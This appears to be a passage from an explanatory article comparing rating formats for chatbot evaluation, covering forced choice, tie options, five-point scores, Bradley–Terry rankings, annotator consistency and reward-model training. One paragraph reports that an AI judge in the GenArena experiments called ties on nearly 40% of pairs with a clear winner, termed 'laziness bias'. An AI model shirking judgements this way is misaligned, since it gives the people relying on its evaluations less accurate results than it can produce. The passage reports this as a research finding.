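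Selecting answers and dropping widely spread ones also raised the reported agreement, from a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. Selecting similar answers would raise agreement even among people who were guessing, so 0.489 better reflects how much two annotators agree.

The annotators had also scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. In 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can distinguish between responses that five-point scores cannot. This is plausible because two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly better, but some of those preferences may be random choices that happened to be consistent.

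Undecided raters may also favour a response because of its position on the screen. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of that gap came from slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%). Raters could be favouring the response they read last, but the second response also got the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% against 33.9%), so stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

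### What comparison removes

A comparison removes the effect of generous and harsh raters. In Kulikov and colleagues' correction, a worker's expected score is the bot's quality plus the worker's generosity, M + B. If one worker judges two bots, B cancels out:

(M₁ + B) − (M₂ + B) = M₁ − M₂.

The researcher therefore doesn't have to estimate anyone's generosity.

Visitors to the website described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) type any question they like, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's developers chose comparisons because they thought it would be difficult to get so many different people to apply the same grading standard.

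### What comparison costs

Comparisons don't measure how good either response is. A common way to turn them into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each bot a strength:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the strengths of the two bots. If a is 1 and b is 0, A wins 73% of the time. If a is 11 and b is 10, A also wins 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so the model gives the same results for two excellent bots as for two terrible ones.

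Lambert notes that the chosen response in a training pair may only be less incorrect than the other. Knowing which response is better can be enough to train a reward model, but not to decide whether a chatbot is good enough to release. A "both are bad" option, like the one *Chatbot Arena* offers, gives some information about absolute quality.

Comparing bots in pairs can also take more work than scoring them as the number of bots grows. With n bots there are n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so six bots make 15 pairs. At 100 judgements per pair, raters make 1,500 judgements and read 3,000 responses. Scoring 100 responses from each of the six bots takes 600 judgements, and raters read 600 responses. Adding a seventh bot requires 600 more comparisons but only 100 more scores.

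The gap shrinks if the researcher wants only a ranking, not a firm result for each pair. With 20 judgements per pair, the 15 pairs take 300 judgements and raters read 600 responses, the same as for scoring. Each bot still appears in 100 comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry model combines into a ranking. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) ranked ten chatbots this way. Paying the crowdworkers cost about $1,300 in total, although comparing all ten bots takes 45 pairs for each set of prompts.

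The Nvidia dataset has both scores and comparisons for the same responses, so researchers can directly test which format trains a better reward model. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two responses. A model trained only on five-point helpfulness scores reached 93.0%. Models trained only on the forced comparisons reached 91.5%, or 92.7% when stronger preferences counted for more. A model trained first on the scores and then on the weighted comparisons reached 93.7%.

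The difference between 93.0% and 92.7% is too small to favour either format. The test consists of comparisons, which should if anything favour training on comparisons, yet training on scores with a midpoint did just as well. Finch and colleagues found that five-point scores separated chatbots better than comparisons did, even though their raters could answer "neither" when comparing.

### Do slight preferences last?

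If slight preferences are mostly guesses, people who judge the same pair again should often switch sides. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* invited ten participants back after three days to repeat 75 comparisons, without showing them their earlier choices. It counted how often people preferred the same response both times, ignoring changes in strength. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts with Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

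| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41% to 74% |

The results are consistent with slight preferences being no more repeatable than coin tosses, but also with their being as stable as strong ones. The gap between the two groups is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The real uncertainty is greater because only ten people made the 75 judgements, so one unusually changeable person could noticeably affect the result. It would take about 150 repeats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

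A 59% repeat rate wouldn't make slight preferences worthless. Suppose a person picks their favourite with probability q each time, independently of what they picked before. They then pick the same response twice with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

If this is 59%, q is about 71%, and if it is 74%, q is about 85%. On this simple model, people with slight preferences still choose their favourite more than twice as often as the alternative, so the average of many such choices would point in the right direction.

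The researchers were more cautious and tested their reward model only on clear preferences. Of the 821 judgements that passed their quality checks, 148 were ties and 291 rated one answer "much better". The model's 72.8% accuracy therefore applies only to the easiest third of the data. A chatbot developer also needs to know how accurate it is on the rest, where people's choices are harder to predict.

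### Preferences that people may not have

A slight preference may change because the person never had one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, argue that RLHF often treats such answers as real preferences. They see three assumptions in the usual method:

1. Each annotator has a preference between the responses.
2. The task measures it.
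3. Combining many annotators' answers recovers what people want.

Other researchers have questioned the third assumption, since people may disagree because their values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse concluded that they had no opinion to report. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, annotators who have to choose will give an answer even when they have no existing preference, and that answer will look the same as one that reflects a preference.

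Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets in which people scored responses on a 100-point scale. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's polite response to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as having no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to inattention or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled view.

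In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. For pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Less consistent annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not cancel out the inconsistency.

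These examples show that some recorded preferences are unstable, but not how many. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, and the classification depends on the researchers' judgement of whether someone could plausibly care about the exchange. PRISM participants could also have given "Hello" a middle score near 50 every time, so adding a midpoint or a tie would not necessarily have prevented the problem.

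Ghafouri and colleagues advise researchers to offer "unsure" or "cannot judge", to track how often people use it and not to penalise them for it. Frequent use may mean the question is ambiguous or the criteria are unclear. They also suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Someone who chose between two responses by tossing a coin would match their earlier choices on 15 or more of 20 repeats only about 2% of the time, so 20 repeats can identify people who guess throughout.

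"Tie" and "unsure" differ in the same way as "neither" and "don't know" on a rating scale. *Chatbot Arena* offers "tie" and "both are bad" to users who are unsure, so its ties may include answers that mean "don't know". Users can also keep chatting with both models until one seems better.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a comparison with four labels: A, B, "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". The instructions let annotators pick "Tie" rather than force a preference when two answers are equivalent. But the fourth label combines two different answers, that both responses are bad and that the annotator can't judge them. Splitting it into two labels would fix this with almost no extra work.

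### The case against a tie option

Supporters of forced choice reply that a tie discards information and gives raters an easy way out. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, leaves ties out of the analysis because they don't show which bot is better. The number of judgements with a winner that a researcher needs is about

n = 2.63 / d²,

where d is how far the better bot's share of the votes is above 50%. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If 56% of raters prefer one bot, d is 0.06 and n is about 731.

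If 18% of judgements are ties, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the total depends on what the raters who chose a tie would do without that option.

| Design | Undecided raters | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tie allowed | Choose the tie | 731 / 0.82 ≈ 891 |
| Forced choice | Guess | 2.63 / (0.82 × 0.06)² ≈ 1,087 |
| Forced choice | Prefer the better bot as often as other raters do | 731 |

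Forcing a choice requires 160 fewer judgements if undecided raters have the same preferences as everyone else, and 196 more if they guess. The two designs require the same number when the undecided raters' lean is about half as strong as everyone else's, which in this example means that about 53% of them choose the better bot, compared with 56% of the others. Lee found that ties are most common when bots are close in quality. Undecided raters are least likely to have a useful lean in those comparisons.

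There is some evidence of a strong hidden lean, but it comes from an AI judge. In the experiments for *GenArena* (2026), a model compared pairs of generated images that people had already judged. When it could call a tie, it did so for nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner, which the researchers call "laziness bias". Without the tie option, its accuracy on those pairs rose from 54.9% to 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, roughly three-quarters of its ties became correct choices, compared with the half expected from guessing.

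That result covers only pairs for which people had named a winner. When people judged two images equally good, any forced choice would be wrong. Crowdworkers may also behave differently from a model. Malhotra and colleagues asked survey respondents who chose the midpoint which way they leaned, and the extra question never improved predictions.

Raters sometimes use a neutral option sparingly. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to book a bargain trip to Iceland before checking one's savings. Ten raters judged each dilemma by choosing one of two actions or "about the same". Neutral votes made up 7% of the total, although raters often disagreed about which action was better. The researchers counted each neutral vote as half a vote for each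 action, and leaving those votes out did not change their main conclusions.

The raters cast fewer than one neutral vote per dilemma on average, so how those votes were treated could hardly have mattered much. They were also choosing between actions with opposite consequences, which may be easier than choosing between two similar chatbot responses.

Removing the tie doesn't stop careless work either. Lee and colleagues let crowdworkers choose a tie, but found 54 cases in which they had picked a clearly worse response. Seven of the roughly one thousand workers accounted for all 54, and their answers tended to disagree with everyone else's. They apparently guessed between the two responses even though a tie would have been safer.

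Researchers who allow ties have to decide how to count them. Lee and colleagues calculated each bot's share of wins both with and without ties in the total. For example, a bot with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties wins 67% of the decided comparisons but 40% of all comparisons, or 60% if each tie counts as half a win. All three figures describe the result fairly, so researchers should publish the number of ties along with whichever share they choose.

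### The formats compared

The table compares the four-point score, the five-point score and the forced choice, and adds a comparison that allows ties.

| Format | What it measures | What an undecided rater does | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-point score | How good one response or conversation is | Picks 2 or 3, which may be a real lean or a guess | Neutral verdicts, and any sign of which raters were undecided |
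| Five-point score | How good one response or conversation is | Can pick 3 | The reason for each 3, and slight preferences that raters didn't report |
| Forced choice between two responses | Which response is better | Picks one, perhaps by guessing or because of its position | How good either response is, and whether the rater saw any difference |
| Comparison with a tie | Which response is better, if either | Can pick the tie | How good either response is, and slight preferences that raters didn't report |
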